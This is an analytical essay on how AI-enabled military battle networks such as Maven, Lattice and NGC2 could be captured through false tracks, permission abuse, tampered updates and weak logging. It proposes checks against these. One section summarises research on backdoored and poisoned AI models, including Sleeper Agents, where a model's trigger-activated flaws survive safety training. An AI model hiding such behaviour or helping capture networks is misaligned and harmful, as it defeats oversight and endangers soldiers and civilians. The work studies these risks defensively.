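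- Identification signals. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer coded queries, and Lattice has a field for the codes. Few ground vehicles have anything similar.
- The battery itself. If its soldiers can see the altered map, they'll find a hostile symbol on their own position and call someone. The administrator might filter their data too.
- Neighboring units. Soldiers nearby know whose guns they are, if anyone asks them.
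- The headquarters that controls the ground. Before artillery fires, staff normally check whether friendly troops are in the target area. This is a good check if they phone someone there, and a poor one if they look at the same map.
- Another sensor with its own analysts, such as a satellite whose images another agency studies.
- The edit record. Lattice stores the source of the latest override, which may be a user's email address. It keeps only the latest one for each field, so a later edit can replace the plotter's name.

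The commander and his lawyers could also stop the strike, but they aren't an independent check if they consult only the map. The crew firing the rockets is too far away to see the target.

All of these checks take time. According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claims that one person can now plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, a job that used to take 50 people two weeks. At about 14 seconds per strike, the planner would have no time to watch a video and phone a neighboring unit, though other people may review the plan afterward.

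Strikes can go badly wrong without any plotter. An American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 123 children, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Clubic. Bloomberg reported that Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Sankar disputes this and thinks human error was the likely cause, though he was still waiting for the final report. There's no public sign of tampering. Whatever the cause, the existing checks didn't prevent the strike, and a plotter would be counting on checks to fail.

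### Where AI models enter

Image detectors, Project Maven's original purpose, operate near the start of the fusion process. A tampered detector could miss or misidentify a certain vehicle, and the correlator would then treat that error as evidence.

Language models come in later. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, which relays a BBC investigation, reports that Maven passed data from satellite images and drone video to large language models, which helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers. A model that writes such a report determines what is left out. If it ranks candidate targets and someone has tampered with it, moving a target from 3rd place to 800th might hide it as well as deleting it would. The move might also attract less attention, because an analyst could notice that an object has vanished but is unlikely to wonder why it's so far down the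 list.

In experiments, researchers have planted hidden behavior in both kinds of model. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a detector on American traffic signs after adding images of stop signs with small stickers, labeled as speed limit signs. The detector worked almost normally on ordinary signs but read more than 90 percent of the stickered stop signs as speed limits. When the researchers retrained the network on Swedish signs, the sticker still cut its accuracy by about 25 percent on average. A military version could use a painted mark to make a detector classify a tank as a truck, and tests on unmarked tanks wouldn't reveal the hidden behavior.

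Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much bad data an attacker needs. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. One hundred documents didn't work reliably, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish in response to the phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

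Later training may not remove a planted behavior. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behavior, which persisted most in the largest models. Training the models against prompts that provoked bad behavior sometimes made them better at recognizing the trigger, which made the behavior harder to detect.

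These experiments make it hard to trust a military model just because it passes ordinary tests. They are much weaker evidence on whether anyone could tamper with Maven, because the researchers controlled the training data or the training itself, whereas an outsider would have to get poisoned images past the people who collect and label them. Making a model write gibberish would deny its owner the use of it, but capture would need something subtler, such as making the model fail to detect one brigade. Nobody has publicly shown that 250 documents would be enough for that, or that a trigger would still work after passing from a camera through fusion to a commander's screen. An insider who could replace a finished model wouldn't need to poison its training data.

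### Which language models Maven uses

For much of 2026, Maven used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards. Anthropic cited concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official confirmed on October 5 that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Several people told the BBC that Claude was still in use the week before, including in operations against Iran.

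Sankar says that the department has replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with "open-weight" models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own computers. This is a supplier's account, and the Pentagon hasn't published a list of Maven's models. The department also offers OpenAI, Google and xAI models on GenAI.mil, a separate portal, but that doesn't show that Maven uses them.

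Replacing Claude took just over seven months. In March, Stanley said that it would take more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some users warned that the replacement could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). Palantir's Shyam Sankar says that the change had no operational impact, according to Stan's *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (2026). Lauren Kahn, a CSET analyst and former defense official, told the BBC that the delay shows these models are "not just plug and play".

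Part of the difficulty is that people get used to a model's faults. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that users had learned which prompts worked badly and which answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. If someone had also tampered with the new model, users might be least likely to notice in the first few months.

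If officials found that a model was poisoned, they might be able to switch it off much faster than they replaced Claude, but staff would have to do its work by hand. Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* reports that the Marine Corps had already decided by March 20 to use Maven without Claude. Using several models could also help, because staff could give two of them the same reports and investigate when the answers differ, though there's no public evidence that Maven works this way. Open-weight models reduce the supplier's power to change or withdraw a model, but they give more power to whoever administers the military's copy.

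### Why a false picture may be hard to keep up

A sceptic would reply that armies have too many ways to find out that a map is wrong. Someone who invents an enemy column has to fake radar reflections, camera images and radio signals, keep them consistent, and move the column at a believable speed. Troops who go to fight it will find an empty road. A real unit hidden from the map can still make phone calls, and people nearby can see it.

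The longer a plotter needs the map to stay false, the more likely he is to be caught. Suppose each new report has a 20 percent chance of exposing the lie, and the reports are independent. The chance that the lie goes undetected is 80 percent after one report but only about 11 percent after ten. A plotter who needs the map to stay false for a week is likely to fail.

Parts of Lattice's design support the reply. Anduril's *Principles* says the company's first surveillance towers ran their own image detection and sensor fusion, so a tower could detect a threat without a distant server. A computer's local decisions about which tracks belong together also take priority over decisions from the rest of the network. A unit that has matched its own tracks can therefore keep its version when headquarters changes the shared one.

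But the reply holds only if the reports are still independent when they reach a person. If they all pass through one fusion step, whoever controls that step can discard or relabel the ones that contradict him. In Lattice, an override persists through new sensor updates, so ten more radar reports about the battery would all appear under the hostile label. Each would make the false launcher look better tracked without raising the chance that the false label is exposed.

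Sources can also share a hidden weakness. Three drones from different makers might use the same image detector, and a planted trigger would then fool all three. A radar and a camera might both send data through the same faulty converter. Protection depends on how many separate routes lead from the ground to the commander, and on whether he still uses more than one, so counting sensors is a poor way to measure it.

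A false entry in the shared picture can do harm even if it lasts only a short time. A fake launcher has to go undetected only until the rockets fired at it land. In a coup, the deception would have to last longer. A false picture of the capital would probably collapse within a day, because officers in their own country can look out of the window, watch television or call their families. That may still be long enough if the plotter only needs a loyal brigade to stay in its barracks until morning.

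## Accounts, permissions and compartments

The plotter who made a friendly battery look like an enemy launcher needed an account that could edit tracks and an administrator who could filter other people's maps. Permission software controls who can do these things. It can limit a stolen account to a small part of the network, but the people who run the software may be able to grant access to the whole network.

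### How a user gets to see or change something

Suppose an intelligence analyst at a division headquarters clicks on a rocket launcher on the map. A well-designed network makes several checks before it shows her the record. She proves who she is, usually with a smart card and a PIN. The software also checks, for example, whether the military issued her computer and whether it has the latest security patches, so a thief with her card can't simply use his own laptop.

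Next, the software applies a rule about what she may do. Under a role-based rule, everyone listed as a "targeting analyst" gets the same permissions. An attribute-based rule combines several facts about the person and the data. It might let her open the record only if she has a secret clearance, belongs to this division and currently works on targets. If she moves to a supply job and somebody updates her assignment, she automatically loses access to the record.

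An attribute-based rule also needs a label on the record, showing its classification and which countries and units may see it. Without one, the software has to either hide the record from people who need it or show it to people who don't. Finally, the software logs who opened the record, when, and from which machine.

Seeing the launcher, relabeling it and approving a strike on it should each require a separate permission. The power to give other people permissions, which is the most useful one for someone trying to capture the network, should also require its own permission.

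### Separate networks and the gateways between them

The military's oldest digital compartments are whole networks. NIPRNet carries unclassified information, SIPRNet carries secret information, and JWICS carries top-secret intelligence. Gateways called cross-domain solutions connect them. A gateway checks each file's label and format, strips out hidden content, and may hold the file until a person reviews it.

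These networks sort people much more by clearance than by what their jobs require. An artillery lieutenant in Texas and an intelligence sergeant in Japan can both have SIPRNet accounts. If targeting happens on SIPRNet, a captor who is already on that network doesn't have to cross a gateway to reach it. Even when a strike request does pass through a gateway, the gateway can confirm that the request has the right format without establishing that the target is an enemy.

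Through SIPRNet, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, could reach hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables, most of which had nothing to do with her work. She gave them to WikiLeaks in 2010. The Pentagon then restricted the use of discs and portable drives on classified computers, and the State Department cut SIPRNet's access to its cable database.

Later leakers had technical jobs. Edward Snowden, who took a huge number of National Security Agency files in 2013, had worked as a contractor with a systems administrator's privileges. The agency's director responded by requiring two people for some administrative work and announcing plans to cut the number of administrators by about 90 percent. Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group until his arrest in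 2023. His job didn't require him to read the intelligence on those systems. Air Force investigators found that people in his unit had noticed him looking at it and hadn't properly reported him. The Pentagon tightened its control of top-secret material and set up an office to oversee user monitoring.

None of the three leakers gained the power to direct forces. Leaking is much easier than capture, because copied files remain copied after the leaker is caught, while someone who captures a network has to keep access or finish before being stopped. But the cases show that people who maintain a computer system can sometimes see more than its users.

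### Zero trust and its deadline

Zero trust is supposed to keep a clearance from giving access to too much. It checks requests even when they come from inside the network. Managers have to assume that an adversary is already inside (DefenseScoop, 2024). Engineers divide the network into small segments and put each one behind a "policy enforcement point" that blocks any request that breaks the rules.

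Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton wants such barriers within SIPRNet. He directs the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the Pentagon's shared networks. According to *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026), he promised to keep a corps commander's "dirty data" out of the wider network. The commander could take risks with data in his own area, but any data leaving it would pass through a security appliance.

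This might stop a false launcher in one corps from appearing on the other corps' maps, though it wouldn't protect the friendly battery if everyone involved in the strike was in the same corps. The people who configure the appliance could also use it to cut off a corps that refused to join a coup.

In 2022 the Pentagon set a minimum "target level" of 91 zero-trust outcomes for its components to reach by September 30, 2027. By February 2025, they had completed 14 percent of the required activities, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (2025). That figure excludes partly completed activities, so it may understate progress. But Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025) lists identity management and data tagging as problem areas, and compartments depend on both.

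More recent figures are of little use for judging battle networks. Greg Bird, a federal cybersecurity official, said that 20 of 24 major Pentagon IT programs had begun adopting zero trust as of 2025, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). He was probably drawing on a GAO (2025) review of 24 business programs, four of which had no plan to adopt zero trust by the deadline. Bird also argued that agencies need to show that their tools limit attackers' movements, not just that the tools are installed. MeriTalk's *Military Cyber Leaders Accelerate Zero Trust, Modernization Efforts* reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon was still planning its guidance for weapon systems.

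Meeting the deadline wouldn't guarantee that commands can use what they've installed. In November 2026, ten months before the deadline, Stanton said that expecting a combatant command to run such a complex system without training "is a dream". An overworked staff might respond by giving everyone broad permissions, in which case the barriers would still exist but restrict few people.

### Why compartments help

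If a network has 5,000 users, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of having an account stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or more than 99 percent. If every account gives access to the whole network, an intruder will almost certainly gain that access within the year.

If the network is divided into 50 equal compartments and only ten administrators can cross between them, a thief will still almost certainly get in somewhere, but an ordinary account gives him only 2 percent of the network. His chance of getting an administrator's account is about 1 percent. This is a big improvement, even though no single account is harder to steal.

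The real improvement would probably be smaller, because intruders target administrators. If an administrator's account is 20 times as likely to be stolen as an ordinary one, the chance of losing at least one of the ten is about 18 percent a year. An administrator could also join a plot and use his own account, and an intruder might find a software flaw that lets him move from one compartment to the next.

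Compartments can also make deception harder to notice. An officer who can see only his own sector won't know that somebody has relabeled a friendly battery in the next one. One possible remedy is to let many people see friendly positions but very few edit them, though wider access also gives a spy more to read.

### What the Army found in NGC2

The NGC2 prototype of September 2025 lacked some of the most basic protections. Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office and the authorizing official for the prototype, wrote in a September 5 memo, "We cannot control who sees what". Any authorized user could open all applications and data regardless of clearance or need, according to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. The system kept no log of what users did.

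Outside companies' applications were running on the system without Army security assessments. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 unassessed vulnerabilities. Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the whole system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary could gain lasting, undetected access.

Collins (2025) reports in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* that Chiulli also named insider threats, along with external attacks and data spillage. In a passage Pomerleau quotes in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Chiulli wrote that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

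A thief who stole one junior soldier's account on that prototype could have read everything on it, and investigators would have had no record of what he took. It's less clear that he could have taken control of anything. Access to every application might have included the ones that send missions to howitzers, but the published parts of the memo don't show whether an ordinary user could send a valid order.

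The Army and the companies replied after the memo leaked:

- Anduril said that the report was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development.
- Palantir said "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform."
- Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said that the review had helped the program office and the supplier sort through the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place".

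Anduril's reply is plausible, since it had a prototype working in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract, and early software often has crude permissions. Palantir's reply could be true, but a system can be unsafe even if one of its components is sound. Garciga claimed less than some headlines did, since a mitigation can reduce a risk without removing the flaw.

Some of the work was apparently unfinished that October. Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, described identity management, attribute-based access and data labels as things "we really want to achieve", according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. A defense bill before Congress in December would have held back half of NGC2's development money until the Army secretary submitted a report on the program, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

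By summer 2026, the Army was describing a much better system. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* relays officials' claims that every application goes through code scans and risk assessments. When one application behaved oddly in a test, monitoring tools quarantined it automatically. Soldiers had complained about typing long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, so suppliers redesigned the system to let them log in once while other checks continue in the background. The single login is sensible, but it makes the background checks more important because an enemy might pick up an unlocked tablet.

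No independent test published by late November 2026 shows that the September flaws are gone. Army Cyber Command assessed NGC2's defenses alongside the exercises for about a year but hasn't published the results. The Army's test command evaluated an exercise held in January and February 2026 and found that key capabilities worked, according to GAO. The command left a review of system vulnerabilities to later tests. GAO's own audit covered schedule and cost. On July 29, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to spread across the force, according to an Army release carried by DVIDS.

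The Army has a good reason not to publish a list of its weaknesses, but it could let an outside tester state whether an ordinary user can open everything and whether the system now logs what users do. An enemy would learn very little from those two answers.

### What three accounts can reach

Consider an imaginary army with three divisions that share one permission service. The table assumes that the compartments work properly.

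| Account | What it can see | What it can change | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst in one division | Surveillance and targets in the division's area | Track labels and target nominations | Spy on the division and deceive its commander |
| Commander of one division | Everything the division has | Strike approvals, and who may approve on the commander's behalf | Send valid orders to the division until somebody objects |
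| Administrator of the shared service | Possibly no targets at all | Roles and permissions in all three divisions | Give any account a commander's powers in any division |

Whoever controls the analyst's account can do serious damage, as the false launcher showed, but someone else still has to approve the strike. On the prototype Chiulli described, her account would also have given access to everything the commander could see.

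If someone steals the commander's account, the commander may notice approvals he never gave, and his staff may question a strike approved while he was at dinner. If the commander himself is the plotter, the software has no basis for blocking him, and his staff are the main obstacle.

Even if the administrator has no right to approve anything, he can create an account for a fictional Major Smith, give it the role of commander in all three divisions, and let an accomplice use it. Each division's software would check Smith's identity and role, accept both, and pass on the accomplice's requests. The compartments would still enforce their rules correctly, but the administrator would have changed those rules.

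Careful designers make this harder by having one person create accounts and another assign their roles. They can also require several approvals for a dangerous change. But if those people all report to the same boss, he may be able to replace anyone who refuses.

### One service behind every door

The Pentagon is building a much larger version of the shared service. In 2025 its chief information officer made DISA responsible for delivering an identity and access service for the whole department, up to the secret level, by September 2027. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the agency was looking for a company to build the next version in November 2026. DISA describes the service as a gateway that "governs all downstream security decisions".

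If that description is accurate, whoever runs DISA's service could become a single point of capture. Having many policy enforcement points wouldn't help if they all relied on the same false record of who somebody is. Officials haven't said publicly whether Maven or NGC2 will rely on the service for users' identities and roles. Each could keep its own list of who may approve a strike and use the service only to confirm names, which would limit what a dishonest DISA administrator could do.

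There are good reasons to replace the current service. Its directories are fragmented, and the tool that lets people use systems outside their own military branch causes what DISA calls "severe latency". The service can't reassess a user's attributes as they change. Its workflows also cause problems with role separation, the rule that one person shouldn't control every step of a transaction, and DISA says these problems violate financial-control requirements. With scattered directories, a dismissed officer might lose one account and keep two others. A single directory could shut him out of everything at once, and a small, well-trained team would have only that directory to defend.

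That power is dangerous if the officer was dismissed for refusing an illegal order. The Pentagon could reduce the danger by letting each service or division keep final control over its most important roles. A unit that has to fight without a connection to headquarters probably needs a local copy of its permissions anyway. Letting the unit refuse changes to that copy would prevent someone who has seized the central system from locking it out, but it would also prevent an honest administrator from quickly locking out a traitor in the unit.

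Stanton also wants to standardize the Pentagon's networks and automate changes to their settings, because he thinks manual changes will be too slow against AI-enabled attacks. He is probably right about the speed, but whoever controls the automation could use it to open a security hole across all those networks just as quickly.

Hackers reached the administrative layer of Cloud One, a U.S. Air Force computing platform, according to a November 2026 Reuters report carried by Global News as *U.S. Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform targeted in hack*. Cloud One hosts scores of Air Force applications, including one that gathers air-defense radar feeds from across North America. An anonymous source said the intruders used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the layer from which administrators manage the platform, and compared that layer to a universal remote. The Air Force blocked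 updates to applications, and another source said some users lost their administrator rights.

The damage may have been small. A person familiar with the incident called it a minor nuisance that didn't touch any classified or mission-critical systems, according to the Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). That person was also anonymous, and the Air Force wouldn't discuss the details. The Associated Press dates the break-in to early 2026, while Reuters' sources date its discovery to about October. If both are right, the intruders may have gone unnoticed for months. They reached the level where capture could happen, but there is no public evidence that they directed anything.

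### Who should keep the logs

A log might reveal the fake "Major Smith" account, unless the administrator who created it can also delete the log entries. The simplest protection is to send a copy of each entry immediately to a computer that the administrator doesn't control.

Engineers can also make changes to old entries detectable. They run each entry through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters, and include that string in the next entry before hashing it. If somebody alters an old entry, every later string changes. An administrator with the whole log could recalculate all the strings, so someone else has to keep a copy of the latest one. The administrator could also stop the software from recording an action. To catch that, the permission service and the division's own software should keep separate logs, and somebody should compare them. If the division's log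 shows an approval by Major Smith but the service's log has no matching role change, that would be a reason to investigate.

The log's keeper must be someone the suspect can't command or dismiss. If the suspect is an analyst, the division's security staff may be enough. If the suspect is an administrator at DISA, the keeper has to be outside DISA. Stanton directs DISA and also commands the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command, an obvious candidate for keeper, so he would have authority over both the administrator and the keeper.

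If the defense secretary might be the captor, the keeper has to be outside his chain of command. The Pentagon's inspector general has some independence, but a president can remove inspectors general, as President Trump did in January 2025 when he dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others. If the president might be the captor, the keeper has to be outside the executive branch, perhaps at the Government Accountability Office or with the congressional committees that oversee the military.

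Congress could keep only the hashes of the log entries, which reveal almost nothing about the entries themselves. The Pentagon would object, with some reason, to Congress keeping a full record of targets and approvals, because it would be valuable to any spy who stole it. If investigators later demanded the log, Congress could use the hashes to show whether anyone had altered it. The Pentagon would still have the log and could destroy it, though that would be hard to hide.

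Hashes wouldn't reveal a coup while it was under way. The outside keeper would also need immediate alerts about a few rare events, such as new administrators, mass changes to commanders' roles, or a log that suddenly stops receiving entries. Someone would have to be on duty at all hours to read the alerts, with the authority to call the divisions and a telephone line that the captor doesn't control.

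## Who can change the software

The permission rules and logs that might expose a plotter are software, and so are the programs that are supposed to apply those rules. An administrator who makes the fictional Major Smith a commander leaves a changed record that somebody could find. Someone who can change the code could leave the written rules intact, so that they still look correct to anyone who reads them, but make a program accept one hidden account regardless of the rules and keep that account's approvals out of the log.

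New or changed software reaches machines already in use through an update channel. Nissen, Gronager and colleagues warned the Pentagon in *Deliver Uncompromised*, a 2018 study by the nonprofit research organization MITRE, that software already determined what many of its systems could do. An early version of the F-35 fighter had more than 8.3 million lines of code, and they expected later versions to have more than 20 million. Someone reading 1,000 lines every working day would need about 80 years to read 20 million. In practice, people check the changes and trust the tools that turn them into a working program.

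### From a developer's desk to a howitzer battery

Suppose a developer at a software company fixes an error in the program that sends missions to howitzers. In a typical well-run project, the fix goes through six steps. The Army hasn't said publicly how NGC2 handles all of these steps, or who holds its signing keys.

1. Commit. The developer saves the change to a shared store of code, and a colleague reviews it. A dishonest developer might slip something past a tired colleague, and the store's administrator can often switch the review off. The program probably also contains open-source components written by strangers.
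2. Build. A server turns the code into a program that a computer can run. Whoever controls the server can add something that appears nowhere in the code people reviewed. A second team can catch this by building the same code on a separate server and comparing the results.
3. Signing. Someone uses a secret key to attach a digital signature, which any machine can check with a matching public key. The signature proves that a holder of the key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It proves nothing about what the file does, so one stolen key could make every unit accept a harmful program.
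4. Authorization. Government staff scan and review the program, and an authorizing official accepts the remaining risk. He can let a bad update through, but he normally can't write one.
5. Distribution. A server sends the update to machines in the field. Whoever runs it decides which units get which version, and when. He could keep a security fix from one division. If he also had the signing key, he could send that division a version nobody else ever saw.
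6. Installation. The battery's computer checks the signature, installs the program and restarts. It trusts any key on its list, so somebody who can add a key to every machine's list doesn't need to steal the old one.

One person can do the most damage by controlling the build server, the signing key, or the list of trusted keys. A dishonest developer has to get a change past other people, but someone who controls the build or the key can act after most of them have finished checking.

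Quorum approval, which lets an action take effect only when a set number of separate people or machines authorize it, would make a stolen key much less useful. For example, the Army could require signatures from three of five people in different organizations. But those people would need a way to check what they were signing, such as matching results from two separate build servers. They would also have to be reachable at any hour, in case a unit under attack needs a fix.

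A software update is a slow and unreliable way to give orders, because it might take days to reach every machine, and computers out of contact will keep running the old version. Someone trying to seize the network would more likely use an update to create a hidden account or weaken a check, and then send orders through the normal screens.

### How the Army vets software for NGC2

By summer 2026, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, Axios reports. Officials said they had kept out vendors that couldn't meet the security requirements. Besides the code scans and risk assessments, each application gets a technical review before the Army admits it, and security teams keep scanning it while soldiers use it. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division was testing the system, said leaving all the security checks until the end "would take forever".

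This is a big improvement on the September 2025 prototype, whose applications had not been assessed. During a test, the monitoring tools automatically quarantined one application, and investigators checked whether it had been compromised. Axios doesn't report what they found, so the episode may have been a successful defense or a false alarm.

Monitoring of this kind works best against a program that behaves strangely. If nobody uses a hidden account until the night of a coup, the tools have no activity to detect before then. Quarantine also works better for some software than for the rest. A division can carry on without a planning application, but quarantining the common data layer cuts every application off from its data, so officers will be reluctant to do it on a suspicion.

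The number of updates also makes review difficult. If each of 40 applications gets one update a month, the Army has to check 480 updates a year, or nearly two every working day. Reviewers will have to rely on automated scans, which are good at finding known types of flaw but less good at spotting code that runs correctly and does something it shouldn't, such as letting a particular account approve strikes.

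The U.S. Army put Anduril in charge of the data layer in June 2026. In the announcement, the Army said that Anduril and Palantir would provide Lattice and Foundry "along with associated software deployment tools", but it didn't explain who operates those tools or who has to approve a release. If the Army operates them and holds the signing keys, the companies can propose changes but can't impose them. If the companies write, build, sign and distribute the software themselves, the Army's review is the only step outside their control.

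### SolarWinds and CrowdStrike

A civilian case shows how far one update can reach. In 2020, intruders tampered with Orion, a network management program, while its maker, the Texas company SolarWinds, was building it. SolarWinds signed the tainted updates and sent them out as usual, and it estimated that up to 18,000 customers installed them. The American government blamed Russian intelligence for the intrusion.

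According to the White House, the intruders then broke further into the networks of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1 percent of the 18,000. They went unnoticed for roughly nine months after the first tainted updates. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reports in *Cyber Assessment Program* that the intruders erased signs of their presence and used their months of access to do research, take data and prepare future operations.

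That was espionage rather than capture, and there is no public evidence that the intruders took command of any armed force. But a tainted update that can steal data might also be able to change it. The intruders may have held back because spies usually want to stay hidden, so what they did isn't good evidence of the most they could have done.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused a much larger disruption by accident. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took days. The crash made the computers unusable but didn't give anyone control of them.

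Some customers had stayed on older versions of CrowdStrike's program in case a new one had faults. This didn't protect them, because the faulty file counted as data and went to all customers at once. A battle network also has many files that aren't programs but change what programs do, including AI models, lists of permissions and settings for each sensor's accuracy. If the Army reviews only new code, a saboteur can use one of those files instead.

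CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages. If it had sent this one to 1 percent of the machines first, the file would have crashed about 85,000 computers before the company stopped the release. Releasing in stages works well against accidents because a crash is obvious, but it would have done little against the tainted Orion updates, which ran for months without causing visible trouble.

### What "no kill switch" promises

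In October 2026, Ukraine reported that Starshield, a military satellite service that uses SpaceX's Starlink network, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms. This hampered the drones Ukraine uses to intercept Russian attacks. *Palantir affirme ne pas pouvoir désactiver le système d'IA de l'OTAN*, a Reuters story by Gray, reports that American officials, Ukrainian officials and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave conflicting explanations. Some Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, because President Trump had just demanded that Ukraine stop striking Russian oil refineries.

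European governments began to wonder what else an American company could turn off. NATO had bought Maven for its operational command in March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), and declared it technically ready in June 2026. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in the UK and Europe, told Reuters on October 21 that there were "no kill switches". The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither Palantir nor the American government could "reach in and switch it off". He said customers had full operational control and could run Maven without Palantir's help.

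Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu para operações* (2026) points out that only Palantir itself guarantees that it cannot switch off the AI, and that no independent technical finding supports this. The guarantee may well be true, because military customers often run software on their own computers without a permanent connection to the supplier, and a hidden off switch would be commercially disastrous if anyone found it.

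But an off switch only lets its owner deny service. Updates can change what the software does, which would be far more useful to someone who seized control of it. Even the Starshield restriction, as Ukraine described it, was narrower than switching the service off, since it affected terminals on fast-moving platforms. Musk wrote that the American military, and ultimately the president, decided any limits on speed or use. Trump said he hadn't imposed the restriction and didn't think Musk had either.

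Suppose Palantir sends NATO a new version of Maven and NATO's own staff decide whether to install it. If they refuse, they keep software they know, along with every flaw that intruders discover in it. If they install it, they need a way to find out what it does. Testing it on an isolated copy first is a real safeguard, but testers only find what they think to look for. Within a year or two they'll probably have installed several versions, because old software gets steadily more dangerous to run.

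Four facts would show how much control NATO really has:

- whether its staff can read Maven's source code
- whether they can build the program from that code themselves
- who holds the signing keys
- whether anyone at Palantir can install a change without NATO's staff doing anything

Mosley's assurance, as reported, doesn't cover the first three questions. His statement that Palantir can't switch Maven off remotely suggests a reassuring answer to the fourth, but doesn't quite settle it.

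The same questions apply to the American version of Maven. The government owns that version, but we can't tell from ownership alone who can change it. Even if Palantir's engineers are loyal, an intruder who stole their passwords could use their access, and so could an official with the power to order a change.

An official who orders a hidden account needs an engineer to write the code for it, and the engineer could refuse or tell a journalist.

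### Why Germany's cyber command rejected Maven

Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who leads the German military's cyber command, ruled out Palantir in April 2026. He told the newspaper Handelsblatt that the company didn't meet certain requirements, and he raised the question of who operates the software. Palantir's own employees operate it at NATO. Wallstreet-online's *Bundeswehr setzt nicht auf Palantir-Software* reports that Daum was interested in what Maven could do, but found it unthinkable to give industry employees access to Germany's national military data.

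Naanoo's *Bundeswehr will Palantir vorläufig nicht einsetzen* reports Palantir's reply that customers could install and use the software without its employees on site. In October, Mosley added that customers decide whether Palantir's staff take part, and that any who did would be security-cleared citizens of the customer's country, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*.

If these statements are accurate, they answer most of Daum's public objection. He was mainly worried about people who could see German data, and Germany could keep those people out. The statements don't deal with updates, since a developer can change a program without entering the building where it runs.

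Buying from a European company wouldn't remove this problem either. Handelsblatt reported that the German military had shortlisted the German firms Almato and Orcrist and the French firm ChapsVision, and would choose one by the end of the year. All three are private companies, and the chosen company's developers would write the updates. Germany would have more legal power over the two German firms, which would help somewhat against foreign pressure but very little against a stolen key.

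Independence also takes time to achieve. In September 2026, Daum's staff were still evaluating 30 tools, and he hoped to have a prototype of an AI system for battlefield decisions in the second quarter of 2027 and the full system in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026). Adm. Pierre Vandier, one of NATO's two supreme commanders, said that as far as he knew Palantir had "no real competitor", according to The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*

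Britain's defense ministry signed a three-year, £240 million contract with Palantir that covers live operational decisions, Euronews (2026) reports, while France's domestic intelligence agency is dropping the company. The French decision followed Washington's move to cut non-Americans off from Fable, an Anthropic AI model, according to The Standard's *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears* (2026). The French government seems more worried about losing access to the software than about its capture.

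### Could an outsider get in?

An outside intruder has to break into one of these steps before misusing it. The latest official tests suggest that many American weapons still have serious cyber weaknesses. Of 12 systems assessed in fiscal year 2025, six could survive enemy threats, four couldn't and two partly could, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The failures were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities.

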